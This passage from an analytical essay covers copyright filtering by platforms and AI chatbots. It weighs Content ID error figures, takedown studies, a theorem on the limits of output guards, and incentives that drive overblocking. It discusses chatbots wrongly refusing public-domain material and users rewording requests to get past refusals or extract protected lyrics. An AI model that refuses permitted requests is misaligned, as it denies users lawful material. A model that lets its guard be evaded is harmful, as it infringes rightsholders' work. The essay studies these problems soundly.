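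Under Feng's rules, the songwriter would write to the party-planning company, which would have to block her song. This respects the company's control over its app, but a small firm would struggle to comply. Feng thinks indemnities can reduce the risk. The process also starts with a notice, which Feng acknowledges is only an allegation, so a German-style penalty for false claims would be a sensible addition.

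*Great Disappearance Acts* (2026) suggests another route, which is to treat automatic copyright filters as high-risk systems under the AI Act because they can restrict free expression. Filters would then have to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The idea is attractive for users because it regulates wrongful blocking directly, though it would be an expensive way to fix occasional minor errors, such as blocking a carol.

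The European Parliament has concentrated on payment. Its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* summarises a resolution of 10 March 2026 that asks the Commission to examine how AI providers could pay for past uses of protected works. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) also describes a call to bar models from the EU market if their training does not comply with EU copyright rules. It notes that the Parliament's text has no legal force and that the Commission has not started a matching legislative procedure. Neither demand would set rules on which excerpts, such as four lines of a song, a filter must let through.

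### Cost, thresholds and state influence

Rules like Germany's cost money because companies have to build flagging tools and pay people to decide complaints. Brieske and Peukert found that large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube complied better than smaller ones, and they worry that regulation could strengthen the big companies' hold on the market. The German Act reduces the burden on small companies. It exempts young companies from filtering if they have up to €10 million in annual EU revenue and no more than five million monthly visitors, and it presumes that companies with up to €1 million in revenue need not filter. An AI law could similarly require audits only from large developers. A legal threshold might also save the party-planning company money, since it would no longer have to pay a lawyer to say how many lines are safe.

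The thresholds are to some extent arbitrary. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *In copyright reform Germany wants to avoid over-blocking* (2020) reports that an earlier draft allowed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes. Parliament's final text limit was less than a sixth of the draft's 1,000 characters, although nothing about quotation had changed in the meantime. Fifteen seconds can also include the most memorable part of a song.

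But the German thresholds determine only what software may block before a person has looked at it, not what is lawful. A critic can flag a longer quotation as lawful, and a rightsholder can complain about a shorter one. If an AI law copied the numbers without these procedures, 160 characters could easily become the most any chatbot would quote.

State influence is a more serious worry, because a government that can list what filters must block can also add to that list. Brussels Signal's *EU ‘disregards censorship concerns’ in review of online policing law* (2025) reports critics' complaints that the EU already uses the Digital Services Act to push platforms to intervene more against speech it considers problematic. However, leaving the choice to companies has not prevented undue restrictions. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group, found in February 2024 that broad and vague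 company rules often restricted lawful speech in six leading AI systems. By April 2025 some models had become more open, apparently without a law requiring it.

Narrow rules help, as does leaving disputes to courts or independent reviewers. Even then, a duty to let lawful material through would mean something different for AI. The German Act stops a platform from blocking a lawful video that a user has already made. A similar duty on a chatbot could force a company to generate a parody it does not want to write, which American courts might well reject under the First Amendment. A more limited law could let companies refuse requests for other reasons but forbid them to cite copyright when refusing to reproduce a public-domain work, such as a carol.

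## How often filters block lawful material

All four views rest on assumptions about how often filters are wrong. If a strict filter rarely blocks a lawful carol, the public loses little when a developer fixes it in place. The more often it blocks them, the stronger the case deployers and users have for an off switch, and the stronger the case legislators have for rules on what a filter must let through. YouTube publishes figures for Content ID, but they are easy to misread.

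### YouTube's figures for 2025

Rightsholders made 2,502,941,368 claims through Content ID in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, so about 8.66 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, were reversed. The dispute rate has hardly changed since YouTube's first report in 2021, when it was 0.5%, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first copyright transparency report 2021* (2022).

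The 0.35% figure leaves out wrong claims that nobody disputed, because YouTube's figures come from disputes, not from an audit of the undisputed claims. If 1% of the undisputed claims in 2025 were wrong, that would add about 25 million errors, almost three times the number of reversals. A later post, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's Transparency Report*, comes close to treating the reversal rate as the error rate when it concludes that the figures for the second half of 2023 do not substantiate worries about overblocking. That conclusion holds only if nearly all the undisputed claims were valid.

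Some evidence suggests that uploaders who don't contest a claim don't necessarily agree with it. According to YouTube, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes in the second half of 2023, and uploaders gave up on 94% of these. Yet uploaders who did appeal, including some who had skipped the first stage, won 54% of the time. In 2025, people who challenged a rejection won 75% of their appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so those who gave up would probably have won less often, but it is hard to believe that they would all have lost.

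Reversals, by contrast, may overcount errors, because some of them may not be corrections. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, and it reports the two together. A record company that ignores a dispute over a video with forty views has not conceded that its claim was wrong. The Kluwer post describes the 2.7 million claims reversed in late 2023 as "abusive", which is too strong for a total that includes honest mistakes and missed deadlines. A rejected dispute is also weak evidence that the claim was valid, since the claimant decides whether to reject it. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.35%.

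Most of these claims also left the video up, because rightsholders chose to monetise over 90% of them. At most about 250 million claims in 2025 could therefore have kept a video from viewers. A mistaken monetisation claim takes advertising money from the uploader, which can matter a great deal to someone who makes videos for a living, but critics of filters are usually more concerned with blocking. A chatbot that refuses to print a carol has no similar option between allowing and blocking. The dispute rate could be much higher among blocked videos than it is overall, because their uploaders have more reason to complain.

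Some rightsholders can search for videos that Content ID missed and claim them by hand. According to YouTube, uploaders disputed 0.97% of these manual claims in the second half of 2023, but only 0.42% of the automatic ones. TorrentFreak reports a similar gap for 2024. The software may make fewer mistakes than people do, but manual claims also involve harder cases. YouTube says Content ID misses some videos because they use a work only fleetingly, and a fleeting use is more likely than a full copy to be a lawful quotation.

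### Two different error rates

Even a perfect audit of YouTube's claims would measure only the share of claims that are wrong. A person with a lawful video wants to know what share of lawful videos the filter catches, which can be a very different number.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of infringing uploads and wrongly claims 1% of lawful ones. On a site where 100 of 10,000 uploads infringe, it makes 90 correct claims and 99 wrong ones, so more than half of its claims are mistakes. On a site where 9,000 of 10,000 uploads infringe, the same filter makes 8,100 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, so only about 0.1% of its claims are mistakes. The party app probably resembles the first site, since most of its users want invitations and menus. The share of mistaken claims on pirate sites would therefore be a poor guide to the share on the app.

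### What happened when people read the notices

The best check on the copyright claims themselves uses old data, from May to October 2013. Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from their archive for that period, and trained law students compared each request with the work it named and the material it targeted. All the requests appeared to come from automated systems.

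In 4.2% of requests, the targeted material plainly was not the copyrighted work. In one example, a British music trade body asked Google to remove a song by the singer Usher, but its link led to the film *House of Usher*. Across the whole archive, 4.2% would be about 4.5 million requests. A larger share, 28.4%, raised some doubt about validity. In 15.4% of requests, the doubt was whether the sender had met the statute's requirements, such as identifying the work properly. Another 7.3% raised a possible fair use defence, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright. The 28.4% deserved a second look, but a doubtful request may still be justified, so the figure is not an error rate.

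The researchers probably undercounted invalid requests. In 26% of cases they could no longer see the material, often because somebody had already taken it down, and they generally assumed that those requests were valid. Some senders were also still asking Google to remove links to the file-hosting site Megaupload long after the authorities shut it down in 2012.

A post on a University of Akron blog attacked the study for generalising from 1,826 requests out of 108 million, and from one search engine. The first complaint is weak, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the archive. The second is much better, and the researchers make it themselves. Google's web search received 99.8% of the requests, the archive left out YouTube, and about 70% of the sampled requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, where infringement is common.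 (Google also paid for part of the work, though the researchers say that it neither directed the study nor saw the results before publication.)

Their second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, shows that people, as well as automated systems, send questionable requests. Individuals and small businesses sent most of the requests in this sample, and 70.2% of the total raised serious doubts. One person sent more than half of all the requests, all on improper grounds. Excluding that person's requests, the share raising serious doubts was still 36.8%.

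YouTube has found something similar among its own complainants. Anyone can request a removal through its public web form, and a team reviews the requests. In the second half of 2023, the team rejected 6.2% of them as likely false claims of ownership and 6.5% as otherwise invalid, for example because the complaint was about a trademark. It rejected only 1.4% in total of the requests made through a second form, which fewer people can use. But YouTube says it cannot determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a licence, so not all the requests it accepted were correct. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals made through the public form, about twenty times the rate for Content ID.

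The worst figure comes from Israel, where Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied complaints. Bar-Ziv reported that 66% of those framed as copyright complaints had nothing to do with infringement and were attempts to suppress things like parodies and bad reviews, according to IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017* (2017). The figure in the web search sample was 2.3%, so the two studies must have looked at very different senders, perhaps film studios using software to find copies of their films in one and businesses trying to remove bad reviews in the other.

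### Test uploads

A researcher who reads notices has to judge afterwards whether the material was lawful. Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, avoided this problem by making the material themselves. In 2013 they uploaded pairs of clips to sites in Israel, then sent complaints and recorded what each site did. In one pair, both clips had the same lawful footage, but only one had copyrighted music. If a site removed only that clip, it was responding to the music.

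A quarter of the video sites and a tenth of the image sites filtered material at upload. After a complaint, half of the video sites removed infringing material, but only 12.5% of the image sites did. Some sites also removed lawful material when asked. IPKat reports Perel's conclusion that the removals followed no particular standard. The sample was small, so the study is more useful for its method than for its measurements. It does show that some sites left infringing material up and some removed lawful material, and the pairs make these mistakes difficult to explain away.

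Gray and Suzor (2020) took the opposite approach in a far bigger study, *Playing with machines*, starting with a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos. They trained a language model to pick out full films, video-game footage, sport and tutorials on defeating copy protection, which gave them about 13 million videos to analyse. They recorded whether each video was no longer available and what explanation YouTube gave. Removal by the uploader was the most common reason, followed by account terminations, Content ID blocks and, last, formal DMCA takedown notices.

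Gray and Suzor did not check whether any removal was correct, and their results show why removal rates are a poor way to judge that. They found many removals of films and sport but few of game footage, apparently because game publishers mostly don't enforce their rights against it. When a game video was removed, the usual reason was a claim from a music company. Someone who looked only at the totals could mistake the publishers' restraint for evidence that Content ID removes few game videos because they are lawful.

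The most direct test of Content ID so far produced much worse numbers than YouTube's. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and checked which ones the system flagged. Their conference abstract reports a rate of 45% for both over-enforcement (flagging videos that should have been left alone) and under-enforcement. They consider the matching technology advanced and blame the over-enforcement on copyright trolls, who make opportunistic claims for money. They also found that the system worked better for major record labels than for independent ones, and attribute these imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID.

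These rates apply to videos that the researchers chose, so they don't show that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong. The abstract doesn't describe the mix of videos. A test that included a lot of old music, for example, would find many more mistakes than a sample of ordinary uploads. Still, the 0.35% figure would be a poor guide for an uploader with the same kind of material as the test videos. The under-enforcement figure should worry rightsholders too. Content ID poorly serves owners such as a songwriter with a handful of songs, who may not qualify to use it.

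### Errors of matching, ownership, expiry and permitted use

Better software would prevent only some of these mistakes. The Usher request was a matching error, in which the sender's system confused two different works. Content ID makes such errors when a reference file contains indistinct sound effects or nature sounds, since one recording of rain sounds much like another. The problem is harder for classical musicians. Berkowitz (2022), in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, explains that filters are not designed to tell a record label's recording from a freelance musician's own performance of the same piece. Two good pianists playing the same Beethoven sonata will sound alike, so a filter tolerant enough to catch a pirated recording with altered pitch may also catch the second pianist's performance.

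Other claims are wrong because the claimant does not own the material, even though the software identified it correctly. YouTube gives the example of a talk show that delivers a whole episode as a reference file, including a clip from a film that a guest is promoting. Content ID may then claim the film-maker's own upload of the film. In another case, a news channel delivered footage of a Mars rover that NASA had put in the public domain, which led to claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA. One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. When YouTube removes the file, it releases every claim that depends on it.

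Whether a recording's copyright has expired depends on its date and the country. TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes a German professor named Kaiser, who posted a video with music by the 17th-century composer Biber in the background. A claim arrived within three minutes. The recording dated from 1962 and was out of copyright in Germany, and YouTube restored the video after Kaiser objected. He then opened a test account for more recordings that were free to use, of Schubert, Puccini and others, and received more claims. A filter could avoid such claims if it had a reliable record of when each recording was published and how long each country protects it. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID does not account for these regional differences.

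For permitted uses, no such record would be enough, because a parody can be lawful even when it matches a hit song that is still in copyright. Erickson and Kretschmer, in *This Video is Unavailable*, followed 1,839 music video parodies on YouTube from January 2012 to December 2016, and 32.9% had come down by the end. That figure isn't an error rate, because some of the parodies may have infringed, and the researchers had begun collecting them for a British government study of whether to allow parody at all. The rate also should not be applied to other videos, because parody is unusually likely to attract takedowns, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* points out.

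Correcting the list of protected lyrics would therefore let the party-planning company use its carols again, but it wouldn't help a critic who wants to quote half a verse of a current hit.

### What is known about AI filters

The evidence on AI services comes mostly from individual cases, which are a risky basis for estimating rates. GEMA's nine songs show that protected lyrics got through, but GEMA had no reason to count the songs that ChatGPT refused to print. In Kadrey v Meta, attempts to extract books from Meta's models largely failed, but they involved a different company, type of text and group of testers. Song lyrics are short and appear all over the web, which makes them easier for a model to memorise than a chapter of a novel.

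GitHub's figure for Copilot, under one per cent of suggestions, measures only how often its matching system finds a match, not how many of those matches a programmer could lawfully have used. Any count of refusals that an AI company might publish would have the same limitation. If a chatbot refused ten million requests for lyrics, readers could not tell from that total how many of the refusals were mistaken.

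A good test would use pairs, as Perel and Elkin-Koren did. A tester could use the same wording to request a verse of a carol and a verse of a recent hit, and see whether the service treats them differently. If it refuses both, it is probably reacting to the word "lyrics" without checking the song's copyright status. Testing licensed text would also require requesting the same song through an app that has a licence, where a refusal would be an error, and through one that doesn't, where a refusal would be correct.

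Testers would also have to decide what counts as letting a song through. A test that checks only for exact wording would miss paraphrases, so it would overstate the performance of a system that rewrites long quotations, like the one in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*.

### A proof that some filters cannot be perfect

Better engineering will fix some of these errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) that for certain rules, no amount of engineering will remove every error.

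The theorem applies to a model that can produce any finite string of characters. A policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and either blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes all others. Such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that an algorithm can determine in finite time whether the policy forbids any given string.

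If an algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden, it can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists. Because the model can produce every string, a search through its prompts and random choices will eventually find a prompt that yields any given string. Running the guard on that prompt and string then determines whether the string is forbidden, so the search and the guard together form a deciding algorithm. Therefore, if no such algorithm can exist, a perfect guard can't exist either.

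A program can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase or 160 consecutive characters from any song on a list. But policies about what a text means or does can be undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every case correctly. One example is a rule against any computer program that would ever delete a user's files. If we take an arbitrary program that doesn't touch the files and add an instruction to delete them once it finishes, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original eventually finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no filter can block all the programs that break the rule and no others.

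For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, an engineer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections, but no perfect guard exists for an undecidable policy. A guard that never lets a forbidden string through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A guard that wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted outputs can still do so rarely in practice, because most possible strings are gibberish or far too long for anyone to encounter. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of ordinary use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and keeps the probability of wrongly blocking a permitted one below any chosen level, such as one in a million. It passes the permitted strings from a large but finite collection of likely outputs and blocks everything else. Building such a guard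 requires knowing which strings in the collection are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can determine this for every collection.

The theorem also does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, as a commercial chatbot's normally do. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle as a huge table with an answer for each one. Building that table would be impractical, but because it could exist, nobody can cite the theorem to excuse a particular chatbot's mistakes.

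A low average error rate is not enough when some users are trying to defeat the filter. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from an adversary, the adversary's chance of getting a forbidden output through, and the least harm such an output does. Suppose one use in a thousand comes from an adversary, half of those succeed, and each success costs a songwriter at least $100. The expected loss is then at least five cents per use, or $50,000 over a million uses, even if the filter almost never fails with ordinary users.

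Copyright poses a more basic problem. The proof assumes that the policy is a fixed set of strings, but copyright law does not define one, because whether an app may print a song can depend on the deployer's licence. A guard that has access only to the prompt and the output will therefore be wrong in some apps, however accurately it analyses the text.

For rules about an output's meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it covers and the kind of adversary it assumes, because a filter that inspects outputs cannot guarantee that a model will never produce prohibited material. A copyright rule could likewise set separate limits on how often a service may refuse public-domain songs to ordinary users and how often it may print protected songs when skilled testers try to extract them. If the rule used a single accuracy score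 instead, a company could offset wrongly blocked public-domain songs by blocking more protected ones.

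## Whether liability causes overblocking and appeals correct it

A company that runs a filter has to decide how sure it must be before it blocks something. If it blocks at the slightest doubt, it will block a lot of lawful material, however good its matching software is. Critics of strict copyright liability think it pushes companies to do this, because they are liable for the infringing material they let through but not for the lawful material they block. Defenders answer that people can appeal when their material is wrongly blocked.

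### When blocking pays

Suppose someone asks the party app for a song, and the provider (the developer or the deployer, whichever runs the filter) estimates a chance p that the answer would infringe copyright. The provider gains b from delivering the answer and expects to pay L if it infringes. The provider does better by blocking when p × L is greater than b, so its threshold for p is b/L.

The numbers in this table are illustrative and based on the assumptions that b is one cent and that a provider that has to pay owes $750, the minimum statutory award for a work in the US.

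| Infringing answers that lead to payment | Expected liability (L) | The provider blocks when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | $750 | 0.0013% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.5 cents | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.75 cents | It never blocks |

In the first row, the provider would refuse to print a carol because of a one-in-a-thousand doubt about its date. In the last row, it would print a hit song it knew was protected.

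Suppose an infringing answer does $5 of harm and a wrongful refusal does $1. Delivering the answer causes 5p dollars of harm on average, and refusing causes 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, or about 17%, which is the best threshold for society. The provider in the middle row comes close to this threshold, but only by chance. The legal rule is the same in all three rows, so overblocking depends on how often rightsholders detect infringement and collect, as well as on what the law entitles them to.

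Real liability is more complicated. A US court makes one statutory award per work, so printing the same song a thousand times does not cost a thousand times $750. But legal fees can exceed the award, and wilful infringement can cost far more. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank may take risks that an established company would not, because it cannot lose more than it has. The Cox ruling also cut L sharply for American companies that merely know their customers infringe. Justice Sotomayor worried in that case that internet providers would stop acting against piracy, which is roughly the outcome in the last row of the table.

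### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The calculation doesn't determine who should face L. One answer, already used to defend deployer responsibility, is the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law and called that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

If nobody in the example has licensed a hit song, the developer can probably avoid the harm most easily, by adding the song to one list that protects it in every app. If the dispute is about a licence, the party-planning company can avoid it most easily. A customer who prints the lyrics in a book and sells it could have avoided that harm by not publishing. Assigning liability to whoever can most easily avoid the harm therefore supports different rules for different mistakes, and gives little support to making one party liable for everything.

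The cheapest-cost-avoider test can also go wrong if a court counts only the burden on the party that takes the precaution. The easiest way for a developer to avoid infringing lyrics is to refuse every request for lyrics, which takes one line of instructions, but most of the burden then falls on users who wanted carols or quotations. A fair comparison must include the lawful answers that each party's precautions would block. On that basis, a deployer with a precise filter may be a cheaper avoider than a developer with a crude one.

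### How platforms treat doubtful notices

Under notice and takedown, platforms have long kept their safe harbour by removing material and risked a lawsuit by leaving it up. Most of the 29 providers in the study by Urban and colleagues said they removed material even when they were unsure about the claim. Four of them granted every request. Another provider, which had a review board for borderline cases, described rejecting a notice as "betting the company".

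The providers' reasons fit the calculation. They could owe heavy statutory damages, whereas someone who sends an abusive notice owes only the damages the victim can prove. An uploader who sues over a wrongful removal must meet a high standard, and providers' terms of service usually limit what the uploader can claim.

Not everyone gave in. Sites with loyal communities and few notices were more willing to refuse, partly because users who feel badly treated can go elsewhere. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of its 21 takedown requests, and Reddit rejected 62% of its 176. Both companies faced the same statute as the four that granted everything. Their b was higher, since a wrongful removal would cost them goodwill, and with so few requests they could afford to have a person read each one. (They may also have received worse requests.)

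These interviews show how providers explain their decisions, and the 29 were not a representative sample. Tests using material whose legal status is known are better evidence that providers remove too much. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes a 2004 test in which Sjoera Nas put an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli on websites and complained on behalf of an invented rightsholder. Seven of ten Dutch providers took the text down, even though the sites stated that it was in the public domain.

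Fiala and Husovec also cite Erickson and Kretschmer's study of music parodies on YouTube, which found that rightsholders' wishes affected how often parodies were taken down, but changes in the legality of parody did not. A legislature can therefore widen an exception with little effect if the people who enforce copyright carry on as before.

### An experiment with mazes

Fiala and Husovec recreated these incentives in a laboratory experiment at Tilburg University with 148 students, using mazes whose correct answers the researchers knew.

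The students played in pairs. One played the provider and had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" took the material down, and answering "no" kept it up. The other played the material's creator and had 30 seconds to study the same maze. Half of the mazes had solutions. Each player started a round with ten tokens, and the creator lost four if the material was taken down, whether or not the takedown was correct.

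The provider's penalties were lopsided, as they are in law. After every five rounds, each maze it had wrongly kept up added ten percentage points to its chance of losing all its earnings from those rounds, while wrongful takedowns added nothing to that risk. The creator could pay two tokens to object, but the objection had only a one-in-four chance of reaching the provider, who could then pay one token to ignore it.

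The providers made more mistakes as they gained experience. They were wrong in 28% of their first 15 decisions and 42% of their last 15, and the share of those mistakes that were wrongful takedowns rose from 59% to 72%. They seem to have learned that looking carefully at the maze paid less than taking things down. Creators also learned to object less often, contesting 20% of takedowns in the early rounds and 12% in the later ones.

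Half of the students then played a version in which an outside body settled disputes. A creator whose objection had failed could pay five tokens to complain to it. If the complaint succeeded, the body reversed the decision, the creator received eight tokens, and the provider bore the cost.

| Last 15 rounds | Without the outside body | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
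| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

The rise in correct outcomes is less impressive than it looks, because Fiala and Husovec programmed the outside body never to make a mistake. Providers' first decisions improved significantly only for easy mazes, where accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Overall, providers made fewer wrongful takedowns. They also seem to have left up more material that should have come down, though that change was not quite statistically significant. The more interesting result is that creators complained once they had a remedy that worked, taking 90 of their 97 chances to use the outside body and winning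 58 times.

The experiment isolates the effect of the incentive, since over-removal appeared without real copyright law or cautious lawyers. But judging a maze is different from judging a parody, the game had no rightsholder, and it is unlikely that half of all real notices are wrong.

With the outside body's charge added to the earlier calculation, a provider that expects to pay a for each wrongful refusal blocks when p is above (b + a)/(L + a). In the middle row of the first table, a charge of about a third of a cent would bring the threshold to the ideal of one in six. In the first row, the charge would have to be about $150. That figure is an average over all wrongful refusals, so if only one refused user in a hundred complained, each successful complaint would have to cost the provider about $15,000. A legislature is unlikely to set a charge that high for wrongly refusing a carol. Where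 liability is very high, lowering it would be more realistic than balancing it with compensation.

### Why people do not object

Few people contest removals outside the laboratory either. Only one of the providers and rightsholders who spoke to Urban and colleagues received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none. One rightsholder had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from the rightsholder's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that did not expect to be sued in those countries.

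IPWatchdog (2016), a website on intellectual property, objected that this was thin evidence for calling the procedure a failure. The study's large sample came from Google's web search, where Google usually has no uploader to notify, so it could not show how often uploaders respond. The objection is fair, because only the study's interviews bear on that point, though other companies have had similar experiences. Automattic (2017), which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, attributes the scarcity of counter-notices to users' fear of expensive litigation, not to a lack of mistakes.

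Survey evidence supports Automattic. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked 1,212 people, recruited online in March 2014, how they would react to several hypothetical situations. Seventy-five percent said that personally receiving a legal notice about something they had posted would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72% said it would make them less likely to share things they had made.

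Penney then asked respondents what they would do if they thought the notice was mistaken. 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they would not, and 30% did not know. Among those who would not or did not know, 81% mentioned the cost, 66% the time and 53% a wish to avoid trouble. About a third did not know how to challenge a notice.

People do not always predict their own behaviour well, and they can easily claim in a survey that they would not be deterred. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) studied actual behaviour by following 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received automated copyright takedowns. The accounts posted less after the takedown. Their daily number of tweets had been rising on average beforehand, and it fell afterwards. But this preliminary analysis had no comparison group. People may be most likely to attract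 a takedown during an unusually busy period, in which case some decline would have followed anyway.

In a later study, *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) combined a survey with an analysis of blogs and Twitter accounts and found that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the deterrent effect. This would be cheap to do, but it wouldn't lower the cost of going to court.

### Disputing a Content ID claim

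YouTube has a private appeal procedure that lets most people avoid going to court. For example, a pianist who uploads her own performance of a Beethoven sonata may receive a claim from a record label whose recording sounds much like hers. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that her first step is to dispute the claim, and that the label, not YouTube, reviews the dispute. YouTube says it cannot judge licences or exceptions such as fair use.

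| Step | Time the claimant has | If the claimant does nothing | If the claimant insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | The claim expires | It can reinstate the claim or request removal of the video |
| Appeal | 7 days | The claim expires | It must request removal to keep the video down |
| Counter-notification | 10 US working days | YouTube restores the video | It must show that it has taken legal action |

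If the label uses all of its time at every stage, the pianist waits about seven weeks, even if she responds on the same day each time. A person whose video the claim has blocked can skip the first step and go straight to an appeal, which saves up to 30 days. Before YouTube added this option, a blocked uploader could wait 30 days for an answer to the dispute and another 30 for an answer to the appeal (Tubefilter, 2022). An uploader who skips the first step loses one chance to persuade the claimant before the dispute becomes a formal legal matter.

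A Content ID claim does not normally harm the uploader's account, but a valid removal request brings a copyright strike. The label can request removal at any point in the process. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, an account with three strikes is subject to termination, all its videos are removed, and its owner cannot open new channels. A single strike expires after 90 days if the uploader completes a short course called Copyright School.

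The counter-notification is the section 512 procedure, so the pianist would have to make a sworn statement and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, even if she lives in Vienna. YouTube forwards the counter-notification to the claimant, but YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* allows a lawyer to submit it for her if she is worried about privacy.

Uploaders can also lose revenue by waiting to dispute a claim. If both sides want to run advertisements on the video, YouTube holds the revenue during the dispute and pays it to the winner. According to YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes*, it holds all revenue since the claim began if the uploader disputes within five days. If the uploader disputes later, YouTube holds only the revenue from the day of the dispute onward, and the claimant keeps the earlier revenue. Many videos get most of their views in the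 first days, so a pianist who takes a week to find out what a public-domain recording is could win the dispute and still lose much of the income.

Uploaders dispute only about one claim in 200, and the procedure may put off some people with good cases. Suppose the pianist's video is worth $20 to her, she would pay $100 to avoid a strike, and she has a 75% chance of winning an appeal. (The dollar amounts are invented, but uploaders won about 75% of their appeals in 2025.) Her expected gain from appealing is $15 and her expected loss from a strike is $25, so it makes sense for her to give up even though she is probably right.

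The strike has a purpose, because without some risk, people who upload whole films could dispute every claim and keep the films online for weeks. A better rule might spare uploaders a strike for losing a first appeal that they made honestly. YouTube could still deal with film pirates, because it already penalises repeated or malicious abuse of the process.

### When a chatbot refuses

The pianist at least knows who claimed her video, which recording it supposedly matched and when the label must answer. Someone who asks the party app for a carol may get only a polite refusal, and often can't tell whether it came from the model's training, the company's system instructions or a copyright filter. Asking the model doesn't help much, because it may have no information about a filter that runs outside it and can still generate a plausible explanation. A programmer whose company has set Copilot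 to block matches may not even notice that it has withheld a suggestion.

A chatbot user also has no claimant to persuade. On YouTube, a record label makes the claim and can withdraw it, whereas a chatbot's provider makes its own guess about p. The provider therefore has to review whether it was too cautious, under the incentives in the first table.

AI companies mostly offer channels for problems other than refusals. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have buttons for reporting a bad answer, which can help the companies improve later versions. OpenAI and Anthropic also accept appeals from people whose accounts they have suspended. Neither channel entitles a user to a decision about a particular refusal, let alone a deadline or a human reviewer. Appeals are much better established on social media, but EFF wrote in 2026 that platforms there had not fully implemented many of the transparency and due-process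 safeguards that researchers and civil-society groups had asked for.

An appeal may not be worth much effort to an individual user. If a carol is worth a dollar to her, she will not spend twenty minutes on a form. But if 10,000 other people will ask for the same carol, correcting the filter's list is worth $10,000 to them together. An AI company could make errors easy to report by telling users when a copyright filter has acted, naming the work it matched, and adding a button that lets any user start a review by reporting that the work is in the public domain.

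For now, a refused user can reword the request or try another service. Rewording often works, but it favours people who are good at it, including those seeking copyrighted lyrics. It can also be risky for honest users. In the GEMA case, the Munich court suggested that a user who provokes an output can become responsible for it, and Microsoft's indemnity excludes customers who evade its safety systems. Someone who repeatedly rewords a request to get a wrongly blocked carol may look, in the logs, much like someone trying to extract a hit song.

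### Whether competition is enough

Supporters of leaving this to the market can argue that appeals matter less when customers can easily switch services, because a chatbot that keeps refusing harmless requests will lose customers to one that doesn't. This raises b in the calculation. If each refusal creates a 1% chance that the customer cancels a $20 subscription, the provider loses an average of 20 cents on top of the original cent, so b is 21 cents. In the middle row of the table, where L is 7.5 cents, the provider would then stop blocking altogether.

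Some evidence from practice supports this. Urban and colleagues found that sites dependent on their users' goodwill resisted doubtful notices more. Google also contests many requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which Fiala and Husovec attribute to its interest in complete search results. Some AI models had looser speech restrictions by 2025, which may be another example.

But competition rewards companies for pleasing customers, and some customers want the lyrics to the hit song. The provider in the example stops blocking both carols and protected lyrics, which helps its subscribers but hurts the songwriter. Competition therefore remedies overblocking only if something else, such as liability, limits underblocking.

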